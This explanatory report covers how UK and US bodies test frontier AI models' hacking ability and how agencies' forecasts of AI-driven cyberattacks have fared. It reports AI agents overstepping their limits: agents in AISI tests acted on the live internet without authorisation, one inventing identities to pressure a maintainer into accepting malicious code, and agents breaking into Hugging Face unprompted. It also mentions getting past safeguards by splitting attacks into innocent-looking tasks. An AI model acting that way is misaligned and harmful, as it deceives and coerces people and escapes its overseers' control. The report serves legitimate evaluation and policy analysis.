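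On 1 December, a week after its alert about familiar weaknesses, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the reason was that two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. The exercise contained no deliberately planted flaws.

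The NCSC's two posts conflict less than their titles suggest. The November post described real attackers, who often used cheap open models against organisations with poor security, while the December post described what two models could do in a test. The NCSC's advice became more urgent but stayed conventional: expose less to the internet and install updates within hours.

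## How the government tests what AI models can do in hacking

The NCSC based its December warning on a test rather than an attack. Evidence from victims comes after the damage is done and shows only what the attackers needed to do. Testers can set harder problems, sometimes before a model goes on sale, which gives defenders time to prepare.

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described rapid progress starting in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small company network. ARTEX was released three months later.

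Testing itself carries risks, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that agents also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 AISI test runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

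### The June order and the voluntary programme

Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a secret benchmark for hacking ability and a voluntary programme for developers. The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer can also choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for instance, get the model early enough to use it to find their own weaknesses.

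The order rules out compulsory licences or approval for new models, but Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that only part of the arrangement is voluntary. A company can decline to hand over a model, but it cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that companies could not see or contest the benchmark used to assign the label. The label creates no duty under the order, so his objection would matter more if a later law attached a duty to it.

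A White House official said the agencies had finished the programme's rules by the August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the order makes the benchmarking process secret but not the voluntary rules, which officials chose not to release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later found that officials still had not released the rules.

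People briefed on White House meetings about the programme told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The rules did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so a developer with a half-finished model would have to ask the government whether it was likely to qualify.

*Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration in October to mandate safety standards and independent testing. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, had argued in August that any regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours of being finalized. AI's pace is a good reason not to write one fixed test into law, but it is a weaker reason to leave testing voluntary, since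 a law could require testing and let experts keep changing the tests.

### What the NSA and CAISI do

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* noted that "access" could mean using a model through its developer's service, running a copy on government computers or receiving it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies in talks with the agency or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model. His remarks didn't establish that the programme was fully operating.

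The NSA also uses these models as well as testing them. Defense One relayed a *New York Times* report that the agency was using a version of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This work shows the NSA what a model can do against real systems, but it also gives the agency reasons to keep its findings secret, even when they would help a company defend its network.

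The NSA's access is not guaranteed either. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls.

CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, does the more public work. It began under the Biden administration as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), which expected the new programme to draw on CAISI's expertise. The centre has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By the time it signed agreements with the last three, it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also give the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards.

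In June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had restricted the centre. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Ted Budd's office refers to reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible, since outside researchers build on the results. The centre did publish a joint assessment with AISI the following month, but it covered a Chinese model, so it did not settle how much the public would learn about American ones.

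### Question sets and hacking puzzles

The simplest tests measure what a model knows about security. A multiple-choice question might describe a badly configured database and ask which setting would keep outsiders away from its backups. With four options, guessing scores 25% on average, so a model that scores 40% may know the answers to only a fifth of the questions. A model that can search the web may do better by looking up the answers. Extra attempts help less than in other tests, because the model usually can't check which of its answers is right. Even a perfect score doesn't show that a model can carry out an attack.

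In a hacking puzzle, the model gets a program or small system with a weakness and must break in and retrieve a hidden flag as proof, as in OpenAI's ExploitGym. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 narrow tasks at four levels.

| Level | Typical human solver | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Has a technical background but little security experience | 18 |
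| Apprentice | One to three years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Three to ten years | 19 |
| Expert | More than ten years | 8 |

A model that passes most expert tasks can do individual jobs that normally need an experienced specialist, but it may still be unable to choose among them and combine them into an intrusion. The expert level in this set also has so few tasks that a single one can move the score by 12.5 percentage points.

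AISI gave each model five attempts per task and reported the average success rate. Testers can instead count a task as solved if any attempt works. A model with a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt has an average success rate of 20%, but a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one when the first failure would alert the defenders.

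Models have improved quickly on these puzzles. According to the newsletter Edge Briefing AI's *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously*, no model could complete any of AISI's expert puzzles in April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI results of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The order of the top two means little, because the 2.8-point gap between them is smaller than the 4.4-point gap between Mythos Preview's two reported scores.

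### Tests on real flaws

Puzzles are artificial, so some testers use flaws from real software. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives each flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well the model finds unknown flaws.

It also gives credit for partial progress, so the percentage is not the share of flaws a model can fully exploit. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% in a joint assessment by CAISI (2026) and AISI, but it reached the final milestone, running code of the attacker's choice, on none of the 41 flaws. The best US models reached it on 20 on average. The Decoder reports overall scores of 76.2% for the leading US models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model in June.

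Those results date from July. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a summary of OpenAI's figures by the consultancy noze. OpenAI had also rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, so that published explanations of them couldn't have been in the model's training data. The same model scored 39% on that version. The newer flaws may also be harder, so the 61-point gap doesn't show how much the model had memorised.

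The security firm Irregular goes further and asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, in a set of challenges it calls FrontierCyber. The firm's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on these challenges.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol scored about the same on all three lower levels. A challenge's difficulty for people evidently predicts its difficulty for a model only imperfectly. The zeros in the last row also show that a model can improve greatly and still fail the hardest challenges.

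To compare models that took different tests, CAISI combines their results with a method based on item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. That would raise a 50% chance to 91%, or a 1% chance to about 9%. Kimi K3's position on the scale is less certain than other models' because CAISI had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone.

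### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. It has to plan, remember what it has found and recover when something fails. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model already has access to the network when each run starts.

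Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. But some steps are more useful to an attacker than others. A model that stops at step 17 may have stolen several passwords but none of the data the attacker wants. AISI also cautioned that the step where a model stalls doesn't explain why it stalled. It may lack a particular skill or lose track of a long plan.

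The comparison with human time makes the score easier to understand, but it depends on AISI's idea of a typical expert and does not measure how long the model takes. Some analysts track the length of task, in human hours, that models can complete at a given success rate. Tokenfeed, an anonymous blog, reported that AISI had estimated that cyber capability doubled every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. If task length grew at these rates, models that could do one-hour tasks would be followed about 14 months later by models that could do eight-hour tasks at the faster rate, or tasks of about three and a half hours at the slower one.

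Token limits affect results on cyber ranges more than on any other test, because a long attack uses a lot of tokens. AISI normally stops a run at 100 million tokens. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* noted that performance was still rising when the models reached the limit, so a model that fails might have succeeded with more tokens.

Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor, argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing a model on its own materially understates the risk, since attackers use it with software and tools built around it. The company gains if the government spends more on this kind of work, but its point is sound, because a model that loses its notes after 50 steps will do better with software that stores them. AISI likewise says it probably underestimated downloadable models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to get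 the best from them.

Ten runs are a small sample. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten about 35% of the time, and testers might then wrongly report that it couldn't complete the attack. Results can also change between versions of a model that share a name. AISI retested Mythos Preview after Anthropic had developed it further, and the number of successes doubled.

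| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | First model to finish |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Also finished Cooling Tower, an industrial range, in 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 in an earlier AISI report |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | Average of 17 steps out of 32 |
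| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Might have succeeded with more time or tokens |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Median of 42.6 hours and $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median of 15.4 hours and $168 |

### The Zero Energy test

Zero Energy, the exercise behind the NCSC's December warning, simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak route planted for the model to find, and its designers followed many standard defensive practices.

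According to Constantin, AISI spent four days in mid-November testing GPT-6.2 Astra, shortly before OpenAI released it. The headline figures of five hours and $50 come from the model's fastest run. The median run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) corrects a misleading comparison between the model's five hours and the designers' five months. Building a secure network is a different job from breaking into it, and AISI did not time human attackers on the range.

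The way the models got in impressed the testers most. Both Astra models formed theories about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This is evidence of an ability that real attacks rarely require.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts are convincing even though the sample is small, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed all 12 times only about 5% of the time. But the result applies to the test conditions, which differed from a real break-in in several ways.

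A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but AISI considers them to have effectively started with a foothold, so the test is weak evidence of whether they could break in from outside. The network had automatic security controls but no team monitoring it. It was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network gives an attacker less to search but also fewer mistakes to exploit, so it is hard to say whether the size helped the models.

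AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because completing the range does not show what else a model could do. In the next version, it plans to separate outside attacks from attacks that start with a foothold. To date it has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so they cannot be compared directly with the newest models from Google or Anthropic.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

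Companies also decide for themselves when a model's hacking ability requires stronger protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has a top level called "Critical". *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) explains that a model reaches this level when it can independently find and exploit zero-days across many well-defended systems. A model can also qualify if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

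OpenAI announced in early September that Astra was its first model at this level, and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November. AISI found that Zero Energy supported the rating, especially under the second criterion. AISI's finding is a useful outside check, although AISI depended on OpenAI for access to the unreleased model.

The models were released despite their "Critical" rating. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on higher-risk security help and reserved a more permissive version for approved users of its Daybreak programme. Anthropic had been more cautious in April, when it withheld the first Mythos Preview from public release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws.

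A model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing the NSA's, or the reverse. OpenAI publishes its criteria, so outsiders can argue about whether a model meets them, but the NSA keeps its threshold secret.

### From a score to a threat

A high score means a model can perform a task under test conditions. Whether anyone is in danger depends on who can get the model, how much an attack costs, who wants to carry one out, and how well the target defends itself.

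Access makes the biggest difference for closed models. AISI ran Zero Energy with safeguards off, but ordinary customers get the model with them on. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, and to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high-risk. An attacker might still use a stolen account or, as the GTG-1002 group did, split an attack into innocent-looking tasks. To judge this risk, officials also need tests in which skilled people try to get the same help from the public version.

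Cost is now a small obstacle. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A human expert at $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the same 20 hours of work. At $85 a run, even a model that succeeded once in ten runs would cost only $850 per success. Real attackers also pay for servers and setup time, but the savings could cover much of both.

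No hacking test measures intent, because the tester supplies the goal. A criminal with a poor model may try every week to attack a water company that a government with a capable model may have no wish to attack. Officials have to learn about intent from intelligence and police work. The exception is an agent that breaks in without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

A model that always succeeds on a test range with no defenders can fail often against a defended network. Suppose it completes a 32-step attack every time on the range, but defenders at a real company have a 5% chance of noticing each step and stop the attack whenever they notice it. The model would then finish about 19% of its attacks. If the chance of noticing were 2%, it would finish about 52%. Small improvements in detection compound over a long attack, which is one reason an attacker with a shorter route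 is harder to stop.

The test could also understate the risk. Zero Energy followed better security practice than many real organisations do, and some of those organisations also have no one watching at night. A model that fails the test might still be able to hack them.

### Whether officials are testing the wrong models

Attackers who used ARTEX mostly chose cheap open-weight (downloadable) models from DeepSeek, so critics can fairly object that a programme for the strongest closed models would have missed much of the danger. The programme's rules exclude open-weight models and cover only the state of the art, so a DeepSeek Flash model would have been ineligible on both grounds.

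Test scores might not have worried anyone either. AISI's comparison covered DeepSeek V4-Pro rather than the Flash models, and V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best models when it was released. Yet attackers broke into real organisations with the cheaper Flash models. Many of the victims had left easier routes open than the one in AISI's range, and ARTEX supplied the planning software and tools, so a low score on a hard test did not show that a model was harmless.

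A weak model can compromise more organisations than a strong one if enough people use it. In an invented example, five groups get past the safeguards of a strong model that succeeds against 90% of targets, while 500 groups download a weak one that succeeds against 10%. If each group attacks 20 organisations, the strong model produces 90 compromises and the weak one 1,000. If every organisation then fixes its obvious weaknesses, and the weak model's success rate falls to 0.1% while the strong model's stays the same, the weak model produces ten compromises and the strong one still produces 90. Tests of weak models are therefore most useful for judging attacks on poorly secured systems, while tests of the strongest models are most useful for judging which attacks will succeed after the obvious weaknesses are fixed.

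Testing the strongest models also gives early warning about downloadable ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A closed model's result therefore roughly indicates what anyone may be able to download without safeguards later that year. AISI warned that downloadable models might not repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same schedule. Kimi K3's results were mixed. It completed The Last Ones three months after Mythos Preview did, but only once in ten attempts, and it was far behind on ExploitBench.

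The objection also matters less for the government's testing as a whole than for the voluntary programme. CAISI and AISI tested Chinese models separately, and neither needs a developer's agreement to test a model that anyone can download. They published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after its release and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. The model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reported that by August researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper and more efficient models.

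The government lacks a way to act before such an open-weight model spreads. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, so a month of testing in advance would arguably be worth more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The administration leaves these models alone partly because it values them for research and low costs, and because Cairncross wants American ones to become the world's first choice.

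Including open models in the programme would help only with developers willing to take part. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the programme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese models. American developers of open models might agree to take part, and according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), officials told the industry on 4 August that they were considering an expansion.

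Officials can test Chinese models soon after release and under more realistic conditions. In a test modelled on the autumn attacks, they would run a cheap DeepSeek model inside ARTEX with a few dollars' worth of tokens and have it attack a copy of a neglected supplier portal while an ordinary security team was on duty. A regional bank could learn more about its own risk from that result than from Zero Energy.

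## How agencies forecast the threat and how the forecasts have fared

Officials who must decide which old systems to replace need forecasts for the coming year, because tests cover only existing models and incident reports cover only past attacks. Several agencies published forecasts before attackers started using ARTEX, so readers can now compare those forecasts with what happened.

### From evidence to a judgement

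US intelligence agencies share a set of rules for analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015). It requires analysts to describe their sources, consider other explanations, and separate information from assumptions and judgements. Congress had demanded clearer statements of uncertainty in 2004, after the intelligence failures before the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

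Suppose that in late August 2026 an official asked an analyst whether attackers would use ARTEX to get into a US government network by the end of the year. The analyst has reports from two security companies. One read the files on an attacker's server. The other inferred the use of ARTEX from traffic patterns and sells a product that blocks it. The analyst would give more weight to the first report and explain why.

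The analyst would then look for ways the answer could be no. Attackers might abandon ARTEX because it is noisy, or concentrate on foreign banks. The analyst would also state any assumption that would change the judgement if it proved false, such as that cheap models will keep accepting requests that attackers present as penetration testing.

The analyst might conclude that a break-in is "likely" and add, in a separate sentence, that confidence is low because the tool is less than two months old and only two companies have reported on it.

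Probability and confidence measure different things. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The same analyst might give a candidate in an unfamiliar country a 50% chance of winning an election, but with low confidence, because a single poll could change the estimate. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. A reader could easily take "high confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is nearly certain.

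### The probability scale

In March 1951 a CIA office wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean a chance of about 65%. When he asked colleagues how they read it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to Collins in *Words of estimative probability*.

Directive 203 deals with this problem by giving each term a range. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar scale that British analysts use.

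| US term | Permitted alternative | US range | Nearest British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
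| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The US and UK scales can define the same word differently. "Unlikely" can mean a chance of up to 45% on the US scale, but only up to about 35% on the UK one. Neither scale includes "may", "might" or "could", which fit almost any probability.

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. AI hacking is complex and changes quickly, so even well-sourced forecasts about it may deserve only moderate confidence.

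### A loose warning in the directive's terms

In its December announcement, the FBI presented ARTEX as part of a "broader shift" towards attacks that AI drives and largely automates. The sentence gives no probability, time frame or level of confidence. The omission probably broke no rule, because the directive does not cover purely law enforcement information, and the FBI drew on its own investigations and reports from victims. CISA is not part of the intelligence community.

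The public evidence would support a version like this:

The number of intrusions worldwide in which AI agents carried out most of the steps was very likely higher in October and November 2026 than in July and August. It is likely to be higher still between January and March 2027. Confidence in the first judgement is moderate. Several governments and companies investigated such intrusions themselves, but none has published comparable monthly totals. Investigators also learned to recognise ARTEX during this period, which inflates the apparent increase. Confidence in the second judgement is low because attackers' tools and defenders' responses are both changing quickly. A sustained fall in attacks on decoy systems would weaken that forecast.

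"Very likely" means a chance of 80% to 95%, and "likely" means 55% to 80%. In April 2027 somebody could check the second judgement against new data and find it wrong, but "a broader shift" is too vague to check this way. The FBI may have secret evidence that would justify stronger wording.

### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is a common measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who gives everything a 50% chance always scores 0.25. If "unlikely" is taken to mean a 30% chance, a forecast that an event is unlikely scores 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does.

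One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. An average over many forecasts is more informative, although a forecaster can improve it by predicting obvious outcomes.

Most public forecasts about AI hacking contain no probabilities, so they have to be judged more crudely, by whether they were specific enough to be proven wrong, whether the timing was right, and whether the forecaster identified the right cause.

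### The British assessment of May 2025

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025, more than a year before the release of ARTEX. The report is the easiest of the main forecasts to score because the agency attached terms from the British probability scale to most of its judgements.

The NCSC thought it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods rather than creating new ones. CISA and the NCSC later described the attacks of autumn 2026 in much the same way. The NCSC also considered it almost certain that most groups outside the most capable states would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. It expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and commercial penetration-testing tools, then sell access to the results as a service.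 The forecast was close to what happened, except that ARTEX was free and hosted attack services were still mostly a prediction in November 2026.

The agency was almost certain that cyber threats would become more frequent and intense. British organisations reported 1,371 cyber incidents to the data protection regulator between July and September 2026, a quarterly record (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*). But security firms blamed data extortion as well as AI, and most of that quarter came before ARTEX was widely known.

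Stevenson (2026) reported in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* that CISA had added 246 entries to its catalogue of exploited flaws by 30 September, one more than in all of 2025 and an annual pace about a third higher. However, a privacy group counted about 10% fewer US data breaches in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Since the October surge, the forecast of more frequent attacks looks correct, but AI's share of the increase remains uncertain.

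#### The judgement on full automation

The NCSC's most testable judgement was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027". It added that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". On the British probability scale, "unlikely" means a roughly 25% to 35% chance.

The known criminal and state campaigns mostly support this. People approved the main steps in the GTG-1002 campaign, and an operator appears to have steered Storm-0940's agents. The Hugging Face intrusion is the strongest counterexample, because OpenAI's agents carried it out without human direction.

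Whether that intrusion counts against the forecast depends partly on the meaning of "advanced", which the NCSC didn't define. The agents were noisy, and Hugging Face stopped them within days. The agency was also writing about deliberate attackers, and nobody had ordered this attack. The deadline is unclear too, because "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. If the intrusion counts, the forecast gets a poor Brier score of about 0.49, though the agency had put the chance of such an attack at roughly one in three.

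### The press judgement of December 2025

A month after Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* reported that fully autonomous AI attacks "remain out of reach" and that attackers still needed special tools, human operators or jailbreaks. But the article opened by calling such attacks seemingly unavoidable, and described a Stanford agent that had beaten nine of ten human researchers at finding flaws in part of the university's network.

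"Out of reach" fairly described the attacks known in December 2025, but it stopped being a useful guide to planning about seven months later, when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. By October 2026, US agencies had published ten practices for handling agents that act against their operators' wishes. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) summarised them for security staff.

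The judgement was more accurate for criminals. An attacker who runs ARTEX uses a special tool, usually chooses the target, and often misleads a model about the purpose of the work. By Axios's criteria, most of the autumn attacks were still not fully autonomous. But they caused serious harm, so full autonomy was a poor threshold for deciding when to worry.

### The Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026

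Each year the US intelligence agencies publish a joint account of the main threats to the country. The 2026 edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) used information available up to 14 March and focused mainly on the following year. Its section on AI mentions that the technology could "influence offensive and defensive cyber operations", but its general section on cyber threats does not mention AI. That section covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal groups, and notes that ransomware gangs were moving to faster, more numerous attacks.

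Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, went further when she presented the document to senators. She said AI would "likely accelerate" cyber threats and help both attackers and defenders work faster (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Her example was an extortion campaign from August 2025 in which attackers used an AI tool against government, health and religious organisations.

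Gabbard's forecast was right about the direction, and the attacks arrived within the year. But she did not define "accelerate", so even a small increase would have confirmed the forecast. The written document's firmest statement about future hacking was that the familiar attackers would "almost certainly" continue. That forecast would earn an excellent Brier score, but it added little information because hardly anyone had expected the attackers to stop.

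A critique in The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's analysis of the cyber landscape but complained that it hedged on specific operations already under way. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* defended the assessment's caution. Analysts can give Congress more detail in secret, so a thin public section doesn't prove that they missed the danger. But a state government or water company could learn little about AI-run attacks from the public document.

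### The private warnings about Mythos

Later in March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos, a model it had not yet released, made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026". One person who had heard about the coming models told Axios that such an attack could happen that year. In a draft blog post that *Fortune* obtained, Anthropic predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond.

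Large-scale attacks did follow in 2026, but the public version of the warning was too vague to be proven wrong. As reported, it gave no starting probability for "much more likely" and didn't define "large-scale". If the chance of an attack rises from 2% to 10%, the attack is five times as likely but still probably won't happen. Officials may have received figures in private.

The predicted cause looks mostly wrong so far. Attackers who used ARTEX favoured DeepSeek's cheap models, and Anthropic's review of notable misuse up to August included no hacking case involving Fable or Mythos. But Anthropic withheld the first Mythos Preview from the public in April because of its own concern, and attackers might have used the model if it had been freely available. A warning will look wrong if people respond by removing the danger, and the record of attacks can't show how many the restriction prevented.

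### The Five Eyes statement of 22 June

Press accounts differ on who issued the best-known forecast of the summer. NTD attributed it to the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, a forum for the bodies that supervise intelligence agencies, while CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* attributed it to intelligence agencies themselves.

*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the original document from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, has six signatories: the heads of the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, of CISA, and of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate. The oversight council did not sign it. CyberScoop's attribution was closer, because all the signatories except CISA's acting director work within intelligence organisations, but they were writing as heads of cyber defence.

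The six officials made their forecast in a two-and-a-half-page call to action for company leaders. It lacks the probability terms and account of the evidence that an intelligence assessment should contain, which affects how much weight the forecast deserves. CyberScoop noted that the officials didn't specifically cite secret sources for their conclusion.

They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and added that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They did not say what would happen within those months, and news outlets interpreted the timeline in different ways.

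- **Better models.** On the most literal reading, frontier models would soon surpass expectations. By November two OpenAI models had solved Britain's hardest hacking exercise, which fits, although the officials didn't record what the industry had expected.
- **Public access.** CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available "within the year". The original contains no such deadline. Downloadable models did improve quickly, but the best restricted models remained well ahead on some tests.
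- **Successful attacks.** NTD wrote that AI might overwhelm governments' and companies' defences within months. Attackers were using ARTEX by August, and breaches followed in the autumn, mostly without the frontier models that the agencies had emphasised.

The original was vague enough that all three versions can be considered partly correct. The agencies gave much clearer practical advice, telling organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, install updates faster, replace unsupported systems and limit access. Those measures would have helped against ARTEX whichever model it used.

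### The FBI's remarks in September

Just before the FBI released its new strategy, Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director of its cyber division, said, "The wave is coming. I don't think we've hit the crest yet," according to CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*. On 30 November, Reuters reported that security firms were turning victims away.

Bilnoski was right that worse was to come, although attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, so the wave had already begun. His remark about the crest is harder to judge because he gave no date, and nobody can identify a peak until attacks have fallen for some time.

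He also described an "exponential increase" in attackers' use of AI. The article cites the new section of the FBI's annual crime report as evidence that AI attacks were having a measurable effect. But that section covers a single year and mostly concerns fraud, so it can't show exponential growth in break-ins.

Bilnoski made a more testable prediction about defence. He said the measures that would have stopped past attacks would also prevent those of the next 18 months, until about March 2028. CISA and the NCSC reached similar conclusions in November. The MONAI Label zero-day is a partial exception, since no update could have stopped it. If attacks like that become common, they will show that his prediction was wrong.

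### Right about the timing, wrong about the route

The ratings below combine the public evidence up to early December 2026. "Cause" means the explanation the forecasters gave for the change they expected.

| Forecast | Specific enough to be wrong? | Timing | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, May 2025 | Mostly, despite undefined terms | Good on the spread of tools, disputed on full automation | Good |
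| Axios, December 2025 | Partly | Overtaken in about seven months | Good for criminals, poor for runaway agents |
| US intelligence agencies, March 2026 | Barely | Good, with a wide window | Right in general terms |
| Anthropic's reported warning, March 2026 | No | Good | Mostly wrong so far |
| Five Eyes, June 2026 | No | Good for attacks | Too focused on frontier models |
| FBI cyber division, September 2026 | Partly | Good on the increase, unknown on the peak | Good |

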